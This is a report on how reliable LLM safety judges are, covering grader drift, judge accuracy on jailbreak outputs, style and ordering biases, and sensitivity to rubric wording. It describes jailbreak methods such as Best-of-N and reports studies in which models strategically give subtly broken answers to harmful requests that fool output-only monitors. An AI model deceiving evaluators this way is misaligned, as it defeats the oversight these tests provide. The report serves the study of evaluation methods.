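The model is 1 point worse by the new grader's standard, but it appears to have improved by 4 points because changing the grader lowered the score by 5 points, and lower scores are better.

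The effect of changing the grader is more certain than the model's 1-point decline. Both graders scored the same outputs from last year, so if there were 1,000 of them, the graders must have disagreed on at least 50. The 1-point decline compares two different sets of outputs. With 1,000 in each, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so the model may not have become worse. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 5,500 outputs from each model. The developer can say with confidence that the new grader is more lenient on last year's outputs and that there is no good evidence the model improved.

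If the old grader is still available, the developer should also run it on this year's outputs. If it flags 11% of them, the model improved by 1 percentage point according to the old grader and got worse by 1 point according to the new one. These figures can't settle which result is right, so people would have to read the outputs on which the graders disagree.

A 5-point drop found by rescoring one old model can't simply be subtracted from every other old score, because the same grader change can affect models differently. In HELM, one set of changes to Perspective lowered text-curie-001's toxic fraction by 1.7 points, raised an Anthropic model's by 0.2 and left most models' fractions unchanged.

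### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable way to keep a grader fixed is to use one with open weights and save a copy along with its prompt, threshold and settings. Pinning a version on a company's servers is less reliable, because the company can withdraw it. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Zhang and Yang also point out that pinning a version on a server doesn't guarantee that its weights stay frozen. However, the best available judge may not have open weights.

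Stored outputs are more useful than a stored grader because any later grader can score them. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study only because other researchers had released their models' outputs or shared them on request. They advise treating scores as outdated if the outputs behind them are unavailable. Publishing the outputs of some safety tests would be irresponsible because they contain working instructions for causing harm. The developer can still keep those outputs privately and rescore them, but outsiders have to trust the result.

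Rescoring everything after each update can be expensive, so Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of stored outputs, called a control set or anchor set, and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the anchor scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore all the earlier models, and flag or remove those they can't rescore. The same idea works for a product in daily use. Li gives each anchor a human label and regularly has the current judge rescore some of them. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed.

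Small anchor sets miss subtle changes. In Li's simulations, 50 anchors revealed the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash only 7% of the time. With 200 anchors and more frequent rescoring, the detection rate was 100% on chatbot answers and 83% on summaries. Frequent checks need a statistical test that accounts for repetition, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. A standard significance test, repeated after each new score, raised an alarm in 75% of the chatbot simulations in which nothing had changed.

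An evaluator should also examine more than the average. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy, and estimate that about 200 calls to the judge are enough to tell them apart.

| What changed | Sign in the anchor set | Remedy | Example from research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores shift but the order stays much the same | Adjust the scores | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 throughout |
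| Order | Items change places more than they do when one version runs twice | Rescore everything or keep the old judge | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones |
| Resolution | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score |

The adjustment for a change of level corrects averages much better than it corrects individual scores, even for Qwen. Zhang and Yang's cut-offs for classifying a change are also provisional, because they set them after seeing some of their data.

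An anchor set is better for detecting a change in the grader than for measuring its size. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Zhang and Yang found a shift towards strictness of 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger pool. For Gemma, the anchors gave the larger figure, 0.30 against 0.11. A set full of borderline cases is sensitive to small changes in a grader and will therefore exaggerate their effect on ordinary outputs. When scores on the anchors shift, the evaluator needs to rescore a representative sample to find out how much the headline figure has changed.

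The easiest remedy is to publish the date, grader version and prompt with every score. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing tool, gives each test a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this practice. Readers can then see that two scores may not be comparable, but not how large the difference is.

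### Why a frozen grader also goes wrong

Language changes, so a grader that never changes becomes less accurate. Hartmann and colleagues object to the missing version numbers but accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective as new slurs and coded insults appeared. If Jigsaw had frozen Perspective in 2020, old and new scores would be comparable, but the football club would still score 0.87.

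Freezing a grader can create a false trend. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful every year, and a frozen grader catches 80% of those with familiar insults but only 20% of those with newer ones. When all the insults are familiar, the harmful outputs it catches make up 8% of all outputs. Once a quarter of the harmful outputs use newer insults, the grader catches 65% of harmful outputs, and the figure falls to 6.5%. The model appears safer even though 10% of its outputs are still harmful.

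Human labels can go out of date in the same way, as Li acknowledges, so an anchor set needs new labels from time to time. The best compromise is probably to run the frozen and updated graders side by side for a while, using the frozen one to compare years and the updated one to estimate current harm. The evaluator should also have people relabel some of the old anchors under the original rubric and keep both sets of labels. If the new labels match the old ones but the grader's scores have changed, the grader has drifted. If the labels have changed too, the annotators' standard may have shifted, or the new annotators may be different people with different views.

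## How often are LLM judges right on the material that safety tests give them?

A judge's measured accuracy is an average over the texts in its validation set, so the same judge can do well on one set and badly on another. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of plain refusals but only 55% of replies that partly comply with a harmful request. Its accuracy is about 90% on a set with 80% refusals and about 64% on a set with 20% refusals.

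Safety tests often give a judge text unlike the text its developers checked it on. Attacks meant to stop a model from refusing can garble its output, and each model has its own style. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

### Results on familiar text

Several judges do well on standard test sets. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight judges on 100 model responses, half of them labeled harmful by a majority of three annotators. The guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed with the annotators on 93% and 92% of the responses. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, agreed on 83%, and Google's ShieldGemma on 70%.

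*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on 596 responses with human labels. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity), and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, had a precision of 81% to 94% but a sensitivity of only 6% to 65%.

On these responses, the classifier flagged about 17% more than the annotators did, and the least sensitive chat model flagged fewer than a tenth as many. The same attack could look highly successful in one paper and nearly useless in another because the papers used different judges.

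### Four judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the outputs of attacks and concluded that the judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. The researchers randomly selected 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests and gave them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B.

They used five attack methods. One sent each request unchanged several times. Two searched automatically for text to add to a request, and one of those used a judge's scores to guide the search. Another had a second language model reword the request. The last, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and picked the output that a judge rated most likely to be harmful.

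People rated 6,642 outputs on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of the outputs themselves, and annotators from the company Labelbox rated the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the Labelbox ratings and agreed with 95% of them about whether the output was harmful.

The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of the judges Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%.

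Average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier had agreed with people on 83% of Eiras and colleagues' examples, but here it correctly judged only 45% of Llama's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Llama's replies to unaltered requests were among its hardest outputs to judge, so the difficulty doesn't come only from elaborate attacks. Accuracy also varied with the type of harm and, more strongly, with the individual request.

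Low accuracy can result from a badly chosen threshold, so the researchers also calculated AUROC (or ROC AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It compares every harmful output with every harmless one and measures how often the harmful one scores higher. Suppose three harmful outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The harmful output has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs was lower than that, between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

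### What the errors do to attack success rates

Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if a judge flags any of the resulting outputs. An attack that produces thousands of outputs gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, so false alarms inflate Best-of-N's measured success rate the most.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. As a hypothetical illustration, if one attack gets a flagged output for 90% of requests but only 15% of the flags are right, its corrected rate is 13.5%. If another attack gets a flagged output for 50% of requests and 60% of the flags are right, its corrected rate is 30%.

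The correction can be too large when a request has several flagged outputs, because the chance that at least one of them is harmful is higher than the precision of a single flag. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request, instead of stopping at the first, to better judge whether the attack really worked.

The researchers also followed attacks that refine their prompts as they go. People did not rate the later outputs as clearly more harmful than the earlier ones. Refinement may still have made harmful outputs more common, but the labels can't show whether it did, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

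### Why the judges look so poor

The judges' accuracy is low partly because of which outputs people labelled. The attacks produced far more outputs than anyone could read, most of them refusals, so the researchers ran them all through a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and labelled only those it flagged. The set therefore leaves out every refusal that StrongREJECT classified correctly, and other judges would probably get most of those right too. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set, and judges with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes.

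Only about 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful according to the human labels. One sentence in the paper gives 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts, 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, show the opposite. The percentages are almost certainly swapped, because the counts fit the paper's remark that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and 22 of those are harmful. A second judge passes all the refusals and classifies 55% of the flagged outputs correctly, harmful and harmless alike, so its accuracy on all 1,000 outputs is 95.5%. The coin-flip result measures how well a judge sorts outputs that another judge has flagged, so it doesn't show that judges get half of all verdicts wrong.

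This second judge would still overstate the harm rate. It flags about 12 harmful outputs and 35 harmless ones, which gives a rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%. Refusals raise the judge's accuracy without making its flags more reliable, and an attack success rate is calculated from the flags. The paper's warning about inflated success rates therefore holds despite the objection to its headline claim.

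However, the study can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it judged harmless. Multiplying a reported success rate by precision can only lower it, and the rate may already be far too low if the judge is as insensitive to harm as some of Gao's chat models.

The choice of judges also limits the result. All four are open-weight models trained specifically to grade safety, and the HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2, from 2023. The study did not test a large general-purpose model following a detailed rubric. It also left out proprietary models as targets, partly because their owners change them without notice and sending them harmful text often led to account suspensions. The researchers expect the same problems with newer models but did not test them.

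Some apparent errors may come from different definitions of harm. Under the study's rubric, a reply that seems to engage but gives incomplete information is harmless, while one that gives some relevant information with heavy caveats is harmful. A judge trained on labels that put the line elsewhere would be marked wrong on many borderline replies. Careless annotation is a less likely explanation, because a perfect judge would still score about 95% if 5% of the labels were wrong.

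### Apologies and storytelling

Judges can also respond to wording unrelated to harm. In many datasets, safe replies usually begin with an apology, because that is how chatbots refuse. A judge could therefore score well on such a dataset by recognising apologies, and readers could not tell this from its rate of agreement with annotators.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether an apology would sway 11 LLM judges. They paired each response with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology. The judges could call the pair a tie, which was the right answer, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy nearly every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is among the papers that cite the resulting figure of 98%.

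The effect is much smaller in ordinary comparisons. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added apologies to all of one model's responses, that model's win rate changed by at most 15 percentage points. Even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison between near-identical texts, but a real difference in content usually outweighs it. A 15-point change could still raise a model's win rate from 45% to 60%.

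The order of the two responses mattered even more, with swaps changing win rates by up to 29 points. Some judges favoured the first response and others the second. An evaluator can easily correct for this by running every comparison in both orders. Longer wording had little effect when the meaning stayed the same, despite the common belief that judges prefer long answers.

Judges that agreed with people more often were not always more resistant to these effects. The judges matched the annotators' majority on 62% to 71% of comparisons, and larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-4o was as sensitive to apologies as its smaller version. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

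Style can also affect verdicts on single responses. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, in a formal news style or as a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were. Bullet points had little effect on the judges' verdicts, but stories had a larger one.

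| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Harmless responses flagged: original | Harmless responses flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges missed more harm in the stories but also raised fewer false alarms. This looks partly like a shift in threshold, as if a narrative tone slightly lowered every harm score. That would favour any tested model that tends to answer in stories, even if its answers were just as harmful as another model's.

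There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of them in their original form and 18 as stories, too large a change to put down to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which is weaker evidence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, in which formatting and paraphrasing also caused errors. No judge was reliable in every setting.

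Judges can also fail to adjust their verdicts when something relevant changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information about a case or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with the standard they acquired in training.

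### Answers that only sound harmful

LLM judges can mistake useless answers for dangerous ones. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that appear to comply but contain subtle mistakes or would not work for some other reason. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested. More capable models were better at producing them, so judges may make this mistake more often as the tested models improve.

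Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, could detect these answers reliably, but only someone with access to those activations can use them. An outside evaluator who has only the text would need an expert to check whether the answer is correct.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the usefulness of jailbroken answers without testing dangerous instructions. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight existing attacks to get answers anyway. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could check whether the attacks had made the models less accurate. On mathematics, all the attacks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

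A judge is right to flag a useless answer from a model that tried to help if the score measures willingness to comply, because the attempt is itself a failure of safety training, but the same flag is a false alarm if the score measures danger to the public. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored compliance, and could mark instructions as harmful even if they would not work. If they had scored real danger instead, the judges' precision would probably have been even lower, and so would the corrected attack success rates.

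### When judges agree with one another

Evaluators often use several judges and trust a verdict on which they agree. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the vote is right 57% of the time, which is hardly an improvement. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

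Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example of a mistake that four judges shared. A user asks a chatbot how to write hate mail to a public figure, and the chatbot cheerfully agrees but lists nonsensical steps such as finding invisible stamps. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all classified the answer as harmful, while a person labelled it harmless. The cheerful tone may have caused the error, though one example can't establish that.

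*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often this happens with a concordance score:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)],

and p is the share of judges that call an output harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 although the judges' verdicts were consistently wrong.

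The paper also reports how accurate a judge was on outputs that the other three judges had misjudged. For one judge, the figure was 17%. If its errors had been independent of the others', its accuracy there would have been about the same as on the whole set. The researchers collected 971 outputs that at most one judge got right, which developers can use to test new judges.

The researchers also proposed a more reliable test made up of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%. Some of that improvement is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A test limited to easily judged requests also doesn't measure how a model handles the others.

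Choosing judges with opposite biases can help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, including one that favoured the first response in a pair and one that favoured the second. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant wording than most individual judges, and it agreed with people about as well as the best of them. But apologies in the responses and response order still affected its verdicts. The researchers also picked the panel after measuring each judge's biases on the same data, so the biases might not cancel out on new responses.

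### Financial advice and overt violence

Judges may also disagree because they apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The chatbot had received 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, and another 56 requests concerning overt harms such as violence.

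On the English replies about overt harms, pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice and automated decisions, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Alpha can be low even when agreement is high because nearly all the judges called most of the replies safe, so they were likely to agree often by chance.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice replies unsafe, explaining that a chatbot should not give such advice in regulated fields. If five judges passed every reply and a sixth rejected 80% of them, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time on average and alpha would be about −0.15, not far from the real results. Haiku may have applied a stricter standard for whether a chatbot should estimate someone's credit score. The study had no human labels,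 so it can't show which judge was right, and people would probably disagree about many of these replies too.

The better agreement about violence is weak evidence of how well judges would agree on replies that describe violence in detail. The chatbot refused most of the requests about violence or gave a standard disclaimer, and refusals are easy to recognise.

Some judges were inconsistent even with themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on reworded versions of the same advice 78% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be justified, because some versions were more cautious than others, and a hedged recommendation can be safer than a confident one. It is harder to justify Gemini calling a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning when it passed the English original, which lacked the same warning.

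### Why some studies find good agreement

According to Bavaresco (2025), earlier evidence on language models as evaluators is mixed, with some studies finding that their judgments correlate well with people's. Much of the difference between studies probably comes from the task. Gabor and colleagues found judges highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, where the code contains the evidence. Judging how much a vague answer would help a criminal requires more guesswork.

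Physics marking allows a fairer comparison because the same models can mark several kinds of work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the markers put the work in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.83 for scientific plots and above 0.6 for structured questions, but near zero for essays.

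Giving the models example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but didn't help them put the essays in the right order. An evaluator who checked only the average would have thought the problem was solved. With 55 essay scripts, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, so a weak relationship is possible. Disagreement among the human markers also limits how closely any model could match their marks.

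The same pattern appears within safety grading. On English replies about overt harms, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges had an alpha of 0.90 for whether the chatbot had refused, 0.60 for whether the reply was safe and 0.03 for whether it was culturally sensitive. Judges can see a refusal in the text, but their ratings of cultural sensitivity depend heavily on how they interpret the term.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, rather than which of two responses is safer. They did not test this, and the judge would still need a definition of misinformation that it can apply.

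## Does a judge's verdict depend on how the rubric is written?

Two teams can write the same policy in different words. If a judge's verdicts depend on which version it receives, the score partly measures the policy's wording. Tests that alter the judged text, for example by adding an apology, don't rule this out.

A verdict should depend only on what the tested system did and what the policy requires. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict, and making the policy stricter should change it only from "safe" to "unsafe", if at all. An evaluator has to check both, because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first check.

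### Rewording the policy and changing its strictness

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) divide the requirement they call policy invariance into three principles. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe". Any remaining instability should fall mainly on cases that people disagree about.

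The judges received 500 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, drawn from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without permission. Another language model rewrote the policy in five ways. Three were meant to keep the meaning: changing the grammar, swapping in synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. The other two changed the emphasis, for instance by turning "must not" into "should avoid".

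Three annotators compared each supposedly equivalent rewrite with the original on six points: how binding the rules were, what they covered, their exceptions, who had to justify the conduct, the default verdict in uncertain cases, and how serious a risk had to be. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed. This is a demanding check, but some equivalences are debatable. One of the paper's examples replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", but an employer can authorise the release of a record without the employee's consent.

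To measure the noise between identical runs, the team also ran the original policy three times and counted how often two runs disagreed. The main measure subtracts this noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewriting − share that change on an identical rerun.

If rewriting the rubric changes 9% of verdicts and rerunning the judge changes 5%, the excess flip rate is 4%. The table gives results for four small, cheap judges and one much larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

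| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

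The paper's headline figure, an excess of up to 9.1%, is DeepSeek's rate after the exceptions were moved. In one case an agent had republished a public-health article, and human annotators labeled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek also labeled it safe in all three runs with the original policy, but labeled it unsafe both after the synonym changes and after the exceptions were moved, with copyright as the stated reason each time.

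Gemini's excess was even higher, at 10.4%, after grammatical changes. When the team repeated the tests later, they replicated DeepSeek's 9%, but Gemini's excess fell to about 2%, possibly because Google had updated the model.

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts, and only one change across all five judges went the wrong way. These judges' verdicts clearly depend on the policy, but other judges' verdicts may not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 17% of verdicts on one model's answers changed, and 32% on another's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty.

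Switching the rubric from strict to lenient changed several times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept its meaning. Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones is therefore too strong for that switch, but it fits smaller changes of meaning better. For example, Claude Haiku's excess flip rate was 4.9% when "must not" became "should avoid" and 6.4% when only the position of the exceptions changed.

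A judge can also change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many of them. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. On records where the two labels agree, a judge should rarely change its verdict, yet the four small judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of them. The policies may explain part of this, because judges were told to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. The benchmark's two standards may have been closer together. Even so, the team counted all these changes as successes when scoring the second principle.

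### Is some of the instability justified?

Ambiguity explains little of the judges' sensitivity to wording, although a small change may reasonably tip the verdict on a finely balanced case. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its strict and lenient human labels agree, and ambiguous if they differ. On clear cases alone, equivalent rewrites still produced an excess flip rate of 2.7% to 6.5% in the four small judges, and the excess was statistically significant for each of them. For the three judges that always returned a readable verdict, the rate on ambiguous cases was similar, at 3.3% to 4.0%.

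The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable, meaning that they happened on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite. This is weaker evidence because it is a share of all flips, including those that an identical rerun would also have produced. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. In Sol's test, two thirds of the cases with paired labels were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 40% of its flips (2/3 × 3/5) would have counted as unreasonable if they had fallen completely at random. Sol's 31% is therefore consistent with a judge that is somewhat noisy and not sensitive to wording at all.

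Separating noise from sensitivity to wording takes more care than a simple subtraction. Suppose a judge calls a case unsafe with probability p under the original policy and q under an equivalent rewrite. An ambiguous case can justify a p near 0.5, but it cannot justify a gap between p and q. If runs are independent, two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while a run of the original and a run of the rewrite disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The excess flip rate for that case is the second minus the first, which simplifies to

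(q − p)(1 − 2p).

When p is 0.5, this is zero whatever q is. When p is 0.6 and q is 1, it is −8%, even though the rewrite has made an inconsistent judge completely consistent. An evaluator can avoid the problem by rerunning the judge under both wordings and subtracting the average of the two rerun rates. The result is (q − p)², which is 16% in this example and zero only if the wording makes no difference. Weng and colleagues reran only the original policy, so Sol's −0.8% is encouraging but does not prove that the wording had no effect on Sol.

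Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) faced the same problem in *JudgeSense*, a study of 25 judges on tasks unrelated to safety. A judge that often disagrees with itself can look stable under rewording because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. They therefore disregard results where a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of identical reruns. In the remaining results, rewording the question lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points when they chose between two answers. A safety rubric that asks for a rating may be similarly sensitive to wording.

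A judge's verdict can also depend on how the scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a test that reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the description of each level. The change affected every judge to some degree, even after the researchers converted the scores back and accounted for variation between repeated runs.

### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

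Weng and colleagues combine their three tests into a Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]).

E is the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips that are unreasonable. A perfect judge scores 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28.

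The paper acknowledges that the weights are the team's own view of how much each failure matters. Nobody has checked them against the damage each failure does in practice. The team chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. Labels such as "fragile", which the paper gives to scores from 0.4 up to 0.6, therefore have no independent meaning.

Using U causes a bigger problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips and perfect direction, so its whole deduction of about 0.46 (5 × 0.3 × 0.31) comes from U, leaving a score of 0.54. A judge that changed only two verdicts in a thousand would score about 0.25 if one of those flips counted as unreasonable.

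The Judge Card, the paper's form for reporting these tests, is more useful than the score because it keeps the components separate. It records the judge's version, the date, the exact policy, the settings, the number of reruns, the flip rates for each kind of rewrite, and replies that the evaluator's software could not read. Gemini returned many such replies, and counting each one as a flip would raise its excess flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

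A card applies only to the policy and date on it. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess among the small judges (1.1%) to the highest (6.1%), while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. When the team repeated the original tests later, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48.

### How flips change a published result

Verdict flips can cancel out, as they often do between reruns, so the flip rate alone doesn't show how much a reported violation rate will change. In this invented example, a judge grades 1,000 runs by each of two agents, and rewording the rubric without changing its meaning flips 4% of the verdicts on each agent.

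| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations under the original wording | 100 (10%) | 110 (11%) |
| Verdicts that change to "unsafe" | 35 | 15 |
| Verdicts that change to "safe" | 5 | 25 |
| Violations under the new wording | 130 (13%) | 100 (10%) |

Agent A can look safer under a rubric's original wording and agent B under the new one, even though neither agent has changed. This could happen if A often shares data with permission, because A's verdicts would then depend more on where the rubric puts the exception for permission. If rewording flips 4% of each agent's verdicts, it can reverse a gap of less than 8 percentage points but not a larger one.

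Real changes in verdicts can be just as lopsided. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, GPT-5.4-mini changed 16 of 200 verdicts to "unsafe" and 5 to "safe". The net change of 11 verdicts would by itself raise a reported violation rate by 5.5 percentage points. The team did not test whether rewording changes the ranking of real agents.

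### One rule at a time or all at once

An evaluator also has to decide whether to show the judge one rule at a time or the whole rule set. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Six judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B, Olmo 3 32B and Muse Glimmer 30B) assessed 500 conversations. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should give the same verdict.

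Judges often reached different verdicts when they were given one rule at a time than when they were given all the rules together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it was given all 57 rules. The two methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

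The difference arose because the judges nearly always applied individual rules more leniently when the other rules were present. They were not simply failing to carry their findings into the overall verdict, since that verdict almost always matched the list when they had to list a verdict on every rule first.

This does not show that the lenient reading is wrong. The study has no human labels, and checking rules separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of conversations under each rule, independently, it will flag about 4% under at least one of two rules and 68% under at least one of 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they took the majority verdict of five repeated calls, so random noise is not the main cause. But a majority vote would not reveal that a judge consistently flags too much when it sees a rule alone. Some of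 the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", which many acceptable answers arguably break.

The results are more worrying for rules that allow no exceptions. Even when the team counted missed violations only for the 20 highest-ranking rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations. Given only the rule against encouraging self-harm, Olmo flagged one reply as breaking it, but it did not flag the same reply for this when given the full set of rules.

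### What reduces the inconsistency

Telling judges to work through the rules one by one did not reliably help. Compared with a plain prompt, requiring a list of verdicts made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, and made no difference to Gemma. Stating which rules take precedence also helped three judges and made two worse.

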